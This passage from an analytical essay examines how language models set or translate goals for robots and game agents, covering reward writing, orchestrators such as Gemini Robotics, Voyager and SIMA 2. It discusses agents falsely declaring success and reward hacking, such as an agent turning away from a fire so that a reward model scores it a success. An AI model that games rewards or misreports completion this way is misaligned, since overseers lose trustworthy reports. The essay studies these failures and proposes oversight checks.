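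A missing fact of this sort is a fairly safe mistake, because the planner finds no plan and the robot stays where it is. A goal that is wrong but reachable is worse. If GPT-4 had written at(mustard-bottle, recycle-bin), the planner would have found a plan to throw out a full bottle of mustard and correctly proved it optimal. An owner who reads the plan in English before the robot moves might notice the mistake, if the English version is accurate.

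The experts' rules offer some protection. For example, they could allow only empty containers in the bin. But GPT-4 also writes the starting state, and if it wrongly lists the mustard bottle as empty, the rule allows the bottle in the bin.

*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty language models and concluded that some can write actions to complete a set of rules and that they may help to write problem files from plain instructions. For safety, it would be more useful to measure goals the planner can't reach separately from goals it reaches but nobody wanted, because a plain success rate counts both as failures.

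### From "open the drawer" to a reward

A formal goal is either true or false. A reward can also express that one outcome is somewhat better than another, which suits movement but gives a translator more to get wrong. In the system that Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built at Google DeepMind, one language model expands the request into a description of the motion by filling in a template. Another turns the description into code that sets the reward. A controller then tries out short sequences of movements in a physics simulation, acts on the best one and plans again. The reward has the form

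R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ),

where each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from some target, n turns that gap into a number that is never negative, and wᵢ is the weight of the term. The best possible reward is 0, when every gap has closed.

For "Open the drawer", the code contains two terms. One asks for the palm of the robot's hand to be near the drawer handle and the other for the drawer to be open. With the default weights and squared gaps, this gives

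R = −5d² − 10(1 − q)²,

where d is the distance from palm to handle in metres and q runs from 0 for a closed drawer to 1 for an open one. If the hand starts half a metre away and the drawer is closed, R is −1.25 − 10 = −11.25. Moving the hand to the handle improves it to −10, and pulling the drawer fully open brings it to 0.

In a simpler version of the system, the language model wrote the code without the description step and often left out the term for the hand. The remaining term describes exactly what the owner wants, but the robot fails. Every movement that doesn't shift the drawer scores the same −10, so the controller gains nothing by approaching the handle. The template fixes this because its first line, which has the palm move close to some object, is required, while several later lines are optional. So the designers, rather than the language model, ensured that the robot would reach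 for the drawer.

The designers added the extra term to help the robot open the drawer, but the controller treats it as part of the goal. It keeps the hand at the handle after the drawer is open because moving away would lower the reward. Something similar happens in a longer demonstration. The user had the robot put an apple in a drawer, with a reward that kept the palm close to the apple, and then told it to let go and move the hand away.

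Suppose the language model gets one number wrong and sets the drawer's target to 0, which means closed. The formula becomes −5d² − 10q². The robot moves its hand to the handle and holds the drawer shut. If the owner pulls it open, the reward falls by up to 10 and the controller searches for actions that would close it. A better controller would make the problem worse, because it would keep the drawer shut more quickly and persistently.

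Yu and colleagues in effect tested the translation and the control separately. For each of 17 tasks, they had the language models write ten reward programs and ran each one 50 times with the same controller. The system handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a version that wrote code calling ready-made movements. For most tasks, the controller succeeded nearly every time once it had a correct reward, so most of the remaining risk was in the translation. The exceptions were a few physically difficult tasks, such as standing on two legs.

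In the prompt, the designers also tell the language model to assume that the robot can do anything, and to use its best judgement when it is unsure of a value. SayCan combines the language model's score with an estimate of feasibility, but here the language model writes the objective without such an estimate. The physics simulation determines which movements are possible, but it allowed some that were too fast for the real robot's hardware, so the designers added a term for the real arm that penalises fast and jerky motion. This penalty is a standing goal, but it is one term in a sum, so another large enough term could outweigh it.

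The same problem affects requests to be careful. In *VoxPoser*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider the instruction to open the top drawer and watch out for the vase. Their language model writes code that calls vision models to locate the handle and the vase. The code then fills a three-dimensional grid of the space around the robot with values, high near the handle and low near the vase. The motion planner combines a map of attraction to the target, with a weight of 2, and a map of avoidance, with a weight of 1, and looks for a path through the high values.

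In an invented example, one position on the way to the drawer is close to the vase and scores 0.9 for attraction and 0.7 for avoidance. Another is well clear of the vase and scores 0.5 and 0. If attraction counts double, the totals are 2 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1 and 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.0, so the planner chooses the position close to the vase. With equal weights the totals would be 0.2 and 0.5, and it would choose the other. The owner supplied the warning and the language model translated it, but the designers set the weights without ever having seen the vase. As with the flower bed, an owner who wants the robot always to keep away from the vase needs a veto rather than a penalty.

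The planner recalculates the path five times a second, but Huang and colleagues reuse the language model's code for a whole sub-task. The vision system can follow the vase if somebody moves it, but the code contains nothing about a glass that somebody puts down next to the drawer during the sub-task. Only the planner's own collision checks might keep the arm away from the glass.

### Who notices when the objective is wrong

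People who write rewards by hand make these mistakes too. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners in which 89% said the rewards they designed were suboptimal. A language model should therefore be judged on whether anyone is in a position to catch its errors.

In the system of Yu and colleagues, the user checks the reward by watching what the robot does. One user had a simulated robot dog stand on its hind legs and then asked for a moonwalk. The first reward was wrong, and the user had to explain that a moonwalk means going backwards while the feet swing as if walking forwards. This kind of check works when the mistake is visible and does no damage before someone spots it, which is less reliably the case for a robot arm near a vase than for a simulated dog.

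Eureka automates much of the checking. Its language model, GPT-4 again, gets a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and writes 16 candidate rewards. The software trains a separate controller on each candidate that runs and scores the results with a fitness function, F, which people have written in advance. The best candidate goes back to the language model, along with a summary of how training went, and the model writes 16 more. Ma and colleagues ran five such rounds and repeated the whole process five times for each task, up to 400 candidates in all. In their notation the aim is to find the reward R that maximises

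F(A(R)),

where A(R) is the controller that training produces from R.

In Eureka, the people who write the fitness function F set the goal, even though the language model writes every line of the reward. If a reward translates the goal badly, the resulting controller gets a low fitness score and the software discards the reward. With GPT-4, Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, performance fell, but the rewards still matched or beat the experts' on most of one set of tasks, as one would expect if F keeps the goal fixed.

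A few of the winning rewards were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards for the same task, yet they trained better controllers as measured by F. This complicates the advice to read the objective. Reading a reward shows what training will favour, but even an expert may not be able to tell from the code whether the resulting behaviour will be what people wanted. Because the language model shapes the controller only during training, a replacement test has to include retraining here too.

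The result then depends on F. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want and that some behaviour, such as running with a stable gait, is hard to express as a formula. For such cases, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's comments, and they show the full exchange for a simulated humanoid learning to run.

An early reward function gave credit for forward speed and alternating legs, and penalised jumping and falling. The humanoid learned what the person called a duck walk, alternating its legs with its body very low. The language model then added a penalty for a low torso and a bonus for height, and the humanoid hopped along on one foot. Both times, training produced an easy way to satisfy the reward terms as written. In the next version, the model added a penalty for unequal use of the legs but dropped the penalty for a low torso. The person noticed and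 asked for it back, and the model restored it. The same rewrite had also dropped the height bonus, but nobody mentioned it, and it is still missing from the final version.

Still, when Ma and colleagues showed pairs of videos to 20 people who hadn't worked on the project, a large majority preferred the humanoid trained with a person's comments to the one that Eureka had optimised for F. The preferred humanoid ran a little more slowly. But the missing bonus shows that when a model rewrites the whole objective at every correction, a request to fix one thing can silently undo another. Comparing each new version with the previous one line by line would have caught both omissions.

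*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) proposes a two-level framework for reinforcement learning in which language models write the rewards. Ma and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could watch the videos and write the comments in place of a person. One model would then write the reward and another would judge the resulting behaviour, leaving the person to supply only the original request.

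## Gemini Robotics: a language model that hands out sub-tasks

In Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind's 2025 robot system, one language model writes the robot's sub-goals and judges whether the robot has reached them. This orchestrator, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, belongs to Google's Gemini family and has extra training in "embodied reasoning", such as pointing to objects in an image or estimating how far a task has progressed. A separate vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes the steps of a task as follows.

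1. The owner makes a request in ordinary language.
2. The orchestrator looks up what it needs, for example with a web search, and splits the request into steps.
3. It sends the first step to the VLA as a sentence.
4. The VLA turns the sentence and the camera images into movement. It can write finer steps of its own first.
5. The orchestrator follows the robot's progress, decides when the step is done, and sends the next step or changes the plan.

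Unlike SayCan's language model, this orchestrator can send any sentence, so the designers no longer fix the possible sub-goals in advance.

*τ₀-VLA* (2026), which describes another robot system with this division of labour, sets out the hand-off formally. The VLA computes its next movements from the camera images o, the state of the robot's body s, and a command c:

movements = VLA(o, s, c).

When the VLA works alone, c is the owner's request. When a higher-level model, the orchestrator, directs it, c is the sub-task the orchestrator has just written. The VLA then no longer receives the request itself, so the sub-tasks have to preserve what the owner wanted. If the owner adds "but leave my grey suit alone" and the orchestrator sends only "put the trousers in the suitcase", the VLA may well pack the suit trousers, because its command doesn't mention the suit.

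### Packing for London

The Gemini Robotics Team illustrate the chain with the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". New sub-goals enter at several points.

| Point in the chain | What it adds | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A suitcase, a trip and a city | The owner |
| Choice of clothes | Clothes that suit the travel itinerary and the weather forecast | The orchestrator, which looks up both with the owner's permission |
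| Instruction to the VLA | "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" | The orchestrator |
| A few seconds of movement | "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" | The VLA |
| A single motion (optional) | "move the gripper to the left" | The VLA |

The orchestrator still translates the owner's request into sub-tasks, but the request leaves so much open that the model chooses nearly everything that goes in the suitcase. The owner never mentioned a jacket, for example, and the model might add a black tie if the itinerary includes a funeral.

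A replacement test can show why the plan includes a rain jacket. The tester keeps the request and both models the same but changes the forecast to a week of sunshine. If the plan no longer includes the jacket, the forecast was the reason for it. If the orchestrator still includes it, the jacket probably comes from the orchestrator's general associations with London, and an owner who wants to travel light has to override that choice.

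The VLA can also write new sub-goals and determine when a step is over, so a log of the orchestrator's instructions alone is incomplete. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot called Apollo packed objects into a white bag, and the VLA wrote a line of text before each stretch of movement. Once the hand had closed on a tennis ball, the text changed from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag, without a separate success detector. Later, a water bottle slipped out of the right hand and landed near the left, and the VLA's next line was to pick it up with the left hand.

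### Eight long tasks

The Gemini Robotics Team tested three versions of the system on eight long tasks with two-armed robots to find out what the orchestrator contributes. For some tasks, such as sorting trash or dealing with a nut allergy, the robot needed information from the web. In others, it had to remember how a desk had looked and restore it, handle clothes on hangers, or put blocks in a drawer in nine distinct steps. The score gave credit for partial progress.

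The VLA alone, writing its own steps, reached at most 44%. The full system often came close to 80%. The third version kept the VLA but used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the orchestrator. On the more complex tasks, the specialised orchestrator scored nearly twice as high. The team also sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | Specialised orchestrator |
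|---|---|---|
| Planning: a wrong plan, or a wrong instruction to the VLA | 25.5% | 9% |
| Success detection: ending a sub-task too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action: the VLA didn't complete the sub-task | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The orchestrator handles both planning and success detection. Together, these account for 71% of the failures with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 59% with the specialised model. The total failure rate is 22.5 percentage points lower with the specialised model, and better planning accounts for 16.5 of those points.

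Planning failures matter most here because they give the robot the wrong goal. If the orchestrator sends the wrong instruction, even a perfect VLA will carry it out, whereas a VLA that drops the jacket was still pursuing the right goal. In these tests, most goal errors arose in the orchestrator, and improving the arm's skills would not have fixed those.

The swap is a replacement test, but it mainly shows a difference in competence. Nothing in the results suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash was pursuing some other outcome. The causes of failure aren't fully separate. Action failures fell from 13% to 9% even though the VLA stayed the same, perhaps because the better orchestrator wrote instructions the VLA could follow more easily, or perhaps by chance.

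The orchestrator's contribution is easier to see when the controller almost never fails. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) replaced the VLA with a script that read the exact state of the simulated world. The script carried out nearly every correct command and did nothing when it couldn't parse one. With the complete orchestration system, about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks succeeded. Removing parts of that system, such as its memory or its written description of the scene, could cut success to nearly zero. The script probably exaggerates the effect of removing them, since a VLA would often attempt something even when a command was worded incorrectly.

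None of these figures count cases where the plan is reasonable but isn't what this owner wanted. When the robot searches the web for trash-sorting rules and follows them, whoever wrote the page has supplied part of the goal. If the page is outdated, the robot can follow its rules correctly and still put trash in the wrong bins. Replacing the orchestrator might not help, because another model could find the same page.

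### Versions 1.6 and 2, and robots that work together

Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, announced a new orchestrator in April. They say that success detection lets an agent choose between retrying a failed attempt and moving on, and that this version is better at combining several camera views to detect success. In a smaller comparison, each model had to point to tools in a picture. Version 1.5 pointed to a wheelbarrow that wasn't there, and version 1.6 didn't. Such a mistake by an orchestrator can send a robot to fetch an object that doesn't exist.

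Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a VLA that controls a humanoid's whole body, including its legs, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, and a new orchestrator called ER 2. The division of labour is the same as before, but tasks now last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The owner still makes only one request, so the models make a larger share of the decisions.

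ER 2 can work with controllers other than Google's. Developers declare a VLA or a navigation program as a tool, and the orchestrator calls it. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new orchestrator did better than version 1.6 in each of three settings, which used a real robot's VLA, a simulated one, and a person controlling the robot remotely. The test with a human operator is useful for tracing goals because it removes the VLA's mistakes, so the remaining failures come mostly from the instructions.

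ER 2's results on judging task completion are mixed. Hansen and Xu had models assign video frames to one of five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 chose the right band 57.4% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing if the bands were equally common. It did better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, an error of that size means pouring about 48 millilitres too much or too little.

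Parada also announced that different kinds of robots can now work together, and Hansen and Xu point to a demonstration in which the humanoid Apollo 2 and a two-armed Franka robot communicate and hand tasks to each other. Neither announcement explains how the robots divide up a goal or which model settles a conflict between them. A hand-over also makes a wrong judgement about completion more serious. If the orchestrator marks the humanoid's step as complete before the jacket is on the table, the other robot will be told to "fold the jacket" when the jacket isn't there, and anyone who reads that instruction will see nothing wrong with it.

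### General-purpose models that drive the robot directly

The orchestrator and the VLA can be the same model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* distinguishes three ways a high-level model can control a robot. It can call skills such as a VLA, as in Gemini Robotics; write a program that runs in place of a skill; or send target positions straight to the low-level controller, which still handles balance and motor commands. The third became a serious option with GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

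*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 22.48% of runs on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for two robot arms. The best of 40 publicly listed policies succeeded in 19.34%, and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, in 0.88%. On tasks that test generalisation, Astra succeeded 30.5% of the time and the best listed policy 10.95%. On tasks that need precision, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and the listed policy 16.75%. Astra's advantage therefore seems to come more from working out what to do than from doing it accurately.

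*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that in this evaluation Astra had a written recipe for each task from the benchmark's wiki. People had therefore supplied part of the plan, so not all the sub-goals can be credited to Astra, even though it was the only model in control. Other evaluations of Astra on the same benchmark, with different tools, guidance and time limits, report success rates as high as 85%. A replacement test on Astra would have to keep the recipes, tools, guidance and time limits fixed.

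Other experiments put a VLA back into the system. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested Astra on the same 50 RoboDojo tasks, both alone and with a VLA called π0.5. Astra completed 13 tasks alone and 24 with π0.5. In the combined runs, 85.6% of the control steps followed π0.5, and Astra generated or corrected the other 14.4%. These percentages don't show which model set the goal, because Astra may have intervened exactly when the arm was reaching for the wrong object. The VLA's training also matters, because this copy of π0.5 had extra training on the benchmark's tasks.

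Direct control extends beyond tabletop tasks. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), Astra throws away trash, opens a door and goes through it, and pushes a chair by setting targets for a robot's arms, torso, head and wheeled base. But direct control is slow: *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a measurement of 18.56 seconds per call when Astra issued actions directly. Many simulations pause while the model computes, but a real kitchen can change in that time, so a goal that was right when the model received its observations may be wrong by the time the arm moves.

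Even so, developers have a reason to drop the hand-off, because it can make a strong model perform worse. In one benchmark that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* discusses, restricting a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to ready-made skills raised its success rate from 11% to 63%. The same restriction lowered Astra's from 92% to 61%, and letting Astra decide when to use a skill raised it to 85%. A list of skills limits what a robot can do, and a call to a skill is easier to read than a series of coordinates. As models improve, keeping these benefits may reduce performance.

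### Sentences and vectors

Some robots have two parts that don't communicate in text. In *Helix*, the robot company Figure's 2025 controller for its humanoids, a vision-language model called System 2 processes camera images and a spoken or written command seven to nine times a second. It condenses what matters for the task into a latent vector, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning in words. A much smaller network, System 1, combines the latest vector with its own visual input and sets the robot's movements 200 times a second.

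Figure trained the two networks together, so each error in the movements led to adjustments in System 1 and, through the vector, in System 2. The numbers in the vector therefore came to represent whatever helped System 1 reproduce the training movements, and nobody assigned them a meaning. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, also from 2025, joins a vision-language module to a module that generates movements, and NVIDIA trained the two modules end to end.

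In the newer Helix 02, System 2 still sends System 1 a vector of numbers. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* calls these "latent goals" and illustrates them for the reader in English, with examples such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". Figure also added System 0, a network that handles balance and coordination 1,000 times a second and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An engineer could have searched that code for a rule about how hard the robot may push, for example, though few owners would have read it.

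In Figure's own tests, a Helix robot told to "Pick up the desert item" picked up a toy cactus with the closest hand. If System 2 passed its choice to System 1 as text, "pick up the toy cactus" could appear in a log before the arm moved, and an overseer could stop it. Helix passes a vector instead, so the overseer learns of the choice by watching the hand. If the hand goes to the wrong object, it is hard to tell whether System 2 selected the wrong object or System 1 reached for the wrong place.

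*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* classifies parts by decisions that an outsider can observe, so it leaves the upper modules of Helix and GR00T N1 unclassified until someone runs a replacement experiment. For example, an experimenter could record the vector from a run with the cactus and insert it into a run where the command is to pick up the ketchup. If the hand goes to the cactus, the vector carries the goal. Almost anyone can edit a sentence, but this experiment requires access to the robot's internals.

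Helix also differs from Gemini Robotics in that its fast controller, System 1, predicts when to stop. It outputs an estimate of the percentage of the task completed along with its movements. Training also influences the goal. Figure used a separate vision-language model to label clips of human-controlled robots with the instruction that would have led to each action, so what a command means to the robot depends partly on what the labeling model inferred about the operators' intentions. Swapping parts of the finished robot would not reveal this influence.

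Text is easier to read, but a readable plan isn't always the plan that the robot follows. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model generated waypoints, positions for the robot to move through, and passed them to a controller that also received images and the instruction. The controller relied so heavily on its other inputs that the waypoints had almost no influence on the final movements. The developers tested for this by changing a waypoint while holding the other inputs fixed, and the same test works on sentences. To check whether Gemini's VLA follows the text it writes before it moves, a tester could change "left hand" to "right hand" and see which hand picks up the bottle.

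Even a VLA that follows its instructions faithfully has to decide many details they leave out. "Pack the rain jacket into the luggage" doesn't cover what to do with the scarf hanging over the jacket, or how hard to pull if a sleeve catches. The VLA's training determines how it handles these details. In Figure's demonstration, Helix 02 closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands are full. This is useful, but an overseer who approved "close the drawer" probably didn't have a hip in mind, and the difference matters if a small child is standing next to the drawer.

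I still think the text hand-off is much better for oversight. It shows the orchestrator's choices, where most of the failures in Google's tests occurred, though it doesn't show everything the controller will do.

### Who decides that the suitcase is packed

The owner supplies the goal in one sentence, and the language model fills in most of its content and decides when the robot has finished. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* separates four questions about any finished action, which help show how much that last decision covers. For the rain jacket, they are whether the VLA accepted the instruction, whether the arm has stopped moving, whether the jacket is in the suitcase, and whether the owner wanted it there. Software can check the first two, and a camera can usually show the third. The orchestrator often has to guess the fourth unless it asks the owner.

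Models tend to declare success when they haven't achieved it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that this was Astra's most common failure on tasks that depend on memory, and that vision-language models that judge other robots' work have a similar bias. The paper also cites an experiment on ten RoboDojo tasks in which the testers stopped the robot's tools from revealing whether a task had succeeded, so the agents had to decide for themselves when to stop. One system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5, and another's fell from 42.0 to 26.1. A home robot must always decide for itself when to stop, because no hidden program checks whether the packing is done.

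The owner can also step in during a task. In ER 2's streaming mode, a new instruction interrupts the model's reasoning and cancels its pending tool calls. The arm may still be moving after a cancel request, so *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends confirming that it has stopped before the robot starts on anything that conflicts with the old goal.

With a text hand-off, an easier safeguard is for the orchestrator to show the owner its packing list before the arm moves, so the owner can strike out the jacket. This takes a few seconds and catches mistakes a success detector would miss, since a detector only checks the suitcase against the list. It works less well for a task with hundreds of decisions, where the owner would have to approve the few that matter and leave the rest to the model. Someone has to pick out those few, and if the orchestrator does it, the owner is again relying on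 its judgement.

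## Voyager and SIMA 2: language models that choose their own tasks

Gemini Robotics does nothing until an owner asks for something. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, gets no requests. The game imposes no storyline, so players decide for themselves whether to chop wood, go fishing or dig for diamonds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, left that decision to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. Voyager runs in a loop:

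1. GPT-4 gets a text description of the agent's situation, including what it carries and what is nearby, and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It writes one next task, such as "mine 5 iron ore".
2. The software retrieves the five stored programs that seem most relevant, and GPT-4 writes a new program for the task.
3. The program runs in the game. Error messages and progress reports, for example that the agent is two planks short, go into the prompt for the next attempt.
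4. A separate call to GPT-4 reads the agent's new situation and judges whether the task is done. If it isn't, this checker suggests a correction and GPT-4 rewrites the program.
5. If the checker accepts the result, the software saves the program in a skill library for later use. After four failed attempts, it adds the task to the list of failures. Either way, GPT-4 then picks another task.

In Voyager, the language model does most of the planning. GPT-4 works out the steps as it writes a program, and ready-made game code carries out the moves, such as mining a block or fighting a named creature. Voyager has no formula to maximise and doesn't search through possible futures. One of the ready-made functions finds its own route, but only to a place that GPT-4's program specifies.

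### Two readings of Voyager's goal

The prompt for choosing tasks opens with a standing goal. The agent should "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide range of tasks and end up better at Minecraft than anyone else. Eight criteria follow, and between them they divide the decisions roughly like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| To seek variety and avoid repetition | The designers |
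| Never to build a shelter, even at night | The designers |
| To avoid placing, building, planting and trading | The designers |
| What counts as "novel and interesting" | GPT-4 |
| Whether to mine, craft, cook or kill next, and how much | GPT-4 |
| Whether the task is done | GPT-4, with worked examples from the designers |

On one reading, GPT-4 only works out the details of a human goal, as an orchestrator does with "Pack the suitcase". If the designers rewrote the prompt's opening line to ask for a long and safe life, and deleted the ban on shelters, the agent would presumably start building shelters. They also steer GPT-4 toward basic skills first by leaving nearby creatures out of the prompt until the agent has completed five tasks, and health, hunger and the time of day until it has completed fifteen.

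On the other reading, GPT-4 is the goal source, because a great many different task lists fit the standing goal. Wang and colleagues list a cat among the creatures that might be near the agent. The prompt includes the suggested task format "Kill [quantity] [mob]", where a mob is any creature, and a request for tasks the agent hasn't done before. Nothing in the prompt rules out killing the cat, though Wang and colleagues don't report that Voyager ever did so.

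Both readings have support, at different levels. The designers set the standing goal, and the model sets each task. The program pursues "mine 5 iron ore", which GPT-4 wrote under instructions from Wang and colleagues. While the agent runs, only GPT-4 changes the task, and nobody can block a task before the agent starts on it, because the checker sees only the result. Editing the prompt is the way to change the agent's general direction, but predicting what it will do in a particular case requires studying the model.

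In the best published test of replacing the task-choosing part, Wang and colleagues used a person's proposals instead of GPT-4's. The person broke a construction job into small steps. In demonstrations with human feedback, Voyager built a house and a Nether Portal (a gateway to another part of the game), which its usual prompt would have kept it from attempting. The program-writing part still worked as before, now toward the new goal.

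A more direct test would keep the prompt, swap the model that proposes tasks and compare the two task lists. Wang and colleagues ran Voyager with a later version of GPT-4 and found about the same performance, but they compared how well the agents explored, not which tasks they chose. Two agents can spend their time very differently and still each collect 60 kinds of item. Even with the same model and prompt, one of the three main runs collected cactus and pufferfish, another snowballs and a spyglass, and the third a clock and a diamond sword. Much of that difference probably reflects where each run took place, since the first crossed a desert and the second a snowy plain. A fair comparison of two models would therefore start both in the same place.

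What GPT-4 proposes also depends on what it already knows. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how language-model agents discover uses for tools, splits the chance of obtaining rotten flesh, which zombies drop, into three factors:

P(success) = P(see a zombie) × P(realise that zombies drop it, having seen one) × P(kill it, having realised this).

GPT-4's training data included text about Minecraft, which helps with the second factor. What players have written about the game therefore probably had a large influence on which tasks it rated as interesting. GPT-4 was also sometimes wrong about the game. For example, it proposed crafting a copper sword, which didn't exist. In Minecraft, such a mistake leads to four failed attempts.

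### What happened when the designers removed parts

Wang and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of Voyager and counted the distinct items the agent collected. The full system collected 63 within 160 rounds of prompting. These numbers are of historical interest, since the models are long obsolete and the experiments had only three runs per method.

| Change | Effect on distinct items |
|---|---|
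| Random tasks instead of GPT-4's choices | 93% fewer |
| No check on whether a task succeeded | 73% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs instead of GPT-4 | About 82% fewer |
| Hand-written list of tasks | Fewer |
| No skill library | Progress levels off in the later stages |

The 93% fall mostly measures competence, so it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 sets the goal than it appears. The random tasks were all possible, because they came from a list of 101 items that Voyager had already obtained, but they were given in an unworkable order. An agent that has to make a diamond sword before it owns a pickaxe will fail however good its programs are.

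The hand-written list of ten tasks, from "Mine 3 wood log" to "Mine 1 diamond", is closer to a real change of goal. Wang and colleagues say such a list takes expertise to write and ignores the agent's situation. They are right, but the comparison is also unfair because it counts how many kinds of item each agent collects. An agent that followed the list perfectly would end up with a diamond but little more than a dozen kinds of item. Voyager itself made a diamond tool in only one of three runs, so the list might have been the better choice for somebody who wanted a diamond.

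In the GPT-3.5 experiment, GPT-4 still picked the tasks and judged the results, so the drop reflects worse programs. Without the checker, the agent could no longer tell whether to try again, and the software had GPT-4 write and revise each program a fixed number of times before moving on. The checker also affects the choice of goals, because the next proposal depends on the lists of completed and failed tasks.

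### Tasks that the checker can't see

The version of GPT-4 that Wang and colleagues used couldn't process images, so the checker works from text, mainly the agent's inventory. It can't verify, for example, whether four torches are in the right place. The prompt therefore rules out tasks that involve placing or building, so the checker's limits narrow the goals the agent can adopt before it attempts any task.

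When the checker gives a verdict, it often relies on indirect evidence. In the designers' examples, rotten flesh in the agent's inventory counts as proof that it killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar counts as proof that it ate. An agent that already carried rotten flesh, or wasn't hungry, could pass the matching check without doing the task. The language model is also told, in its prompt for writing programs, that the check uses the final inventory. The checker missed some real successes too, such as when it failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

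If the checker wrongly accepts a program, the program goes into the skill library, where later programs may call it. But a person can read the program and delete it, and the mistake doesn't change GPT-4 itself.

### SIMA 2 and scores that become training data

SIMA 2 is Google DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional video games. It is a small Gemini model with further training, mostly on recordings of people playing, and it takes in the picture on the screen and outputs key presses and mouse movements. In ordinary use a person tells it what to do. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) also describes a way for it to improve in a new game without further human play. Three Gemini models take part:

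1. The task setter proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve from where it is.
2. The agent attempts it.
3. The reward model watches a video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The attempt and its score go into a dataset, and the developers train the agent on it.
5. The task setter can use the scores to concentrate on the agent's weaker skills.

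*SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the agent, presents this as learning without human demonstrations or intervention. People still supply much of the goal. They choose the game, and in the main experiment they prompted the task setter to focus on skills that help a player progress. They also wrote the scoring rubric and adjusted it until its scores matched human preferences on a small set of videos. The rubric rewards "directedness", meaning no unnecessary actions, so it isn't obvious how it would score a robot that went round a flower bed.

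The SIMA Team tried the method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that wasn't in the agent's training. The original agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 points on every task and had a higher average score than experienced human players. However, the same reward model produced both the training signal and these scores, so the scores can't be used to detect that model's mistakes.

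Suppose the task is to put out a campfire. In 100 attempts, the agent puts the fire out 20 times and turns until the fire is out of view 30 times. If the reward model can't distinguish these outcomes, it records 50 successes, of which 60% are false. Training that favours high scores will then make the agent turn away more often, so its measured success rate rises even though the fire is still burning in those attempts. Because the skill appears to have improved, the task setter moves on to other tasks. The mistake is now spread through the agent's weights rather than contained in a program in a library, so somebody has to notice it and train the agent further to remove it.

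Nothing in the results suggests errors on that scale. After the agent had trained for longer with the task setter, people instructed it step by step through ASKA's early stages. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules, not a Gemini model, determine whether the agent has enough wood for a shelter, so this is independent evidence that the scores tracked real skill. The test shows that the agent became more capable, but not which tasks the task setter tends to choose, because people chose the goals.

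The SIMA Team also trained the agent in city scenes from Genie 3, a world model that generates a playable environment from text or an image. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. In these experiments a learned model also generates the world, so there is no separate game with rules, such as those about fires and firewood, and judging success depends almost entirely on how the reward model scores the images.

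### When one model family proposes, acts and grades

Safety training mostly teaches language models to decline harmful requests, but an agent that sets its own tasks may never get one. A developer therefore has to know which tasks the agent comes up with unprompted, and refusal tests reveal little about that. In SayCan, a bad preference in the language model could only influence which skills were chosen for a request the owner had made, whereas in Voyager it could determine the task itself. This makes the language model's training more important in agents that set their own tasks than in designs where a person supplies each goal.

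Proposed tasks are at least easy to inspect. A developer can give the task setter thousands of situations and read the task it writes for each, without running the agent. For a household robot, the situations should include pets, medicines and other people's belongings.

Such inspection is more important when the proposer and the grader come from the same model family. Suppose 1% of proposed tasks would damage something the owner values. If the grader approves 10% of these, one proposal in a thousand is both harmful and rewarded. If the grader misses the same harms as the proposer and approves 80%, the figure is eight in a thousand, and each becomes a training example for the next round. Separate copies of a model don't help much if they learned the same wrong thing from the same data.

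How often this happens in SIMA 2 is unknown. The SIMA Team report no error rate for the reward model and no test for mistakes it shares with the task setter or the agent. They already have programs that judge some ASKA tasks by reading text on the game screen, so they could fairly easily run these on the attempts the reward model scored and see where the two disagree. That would give only part of the answer, because the programs cover only outcomes that the screen displays. People would have to rate a sample of the rest.

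### Newer agents that set their own tasks

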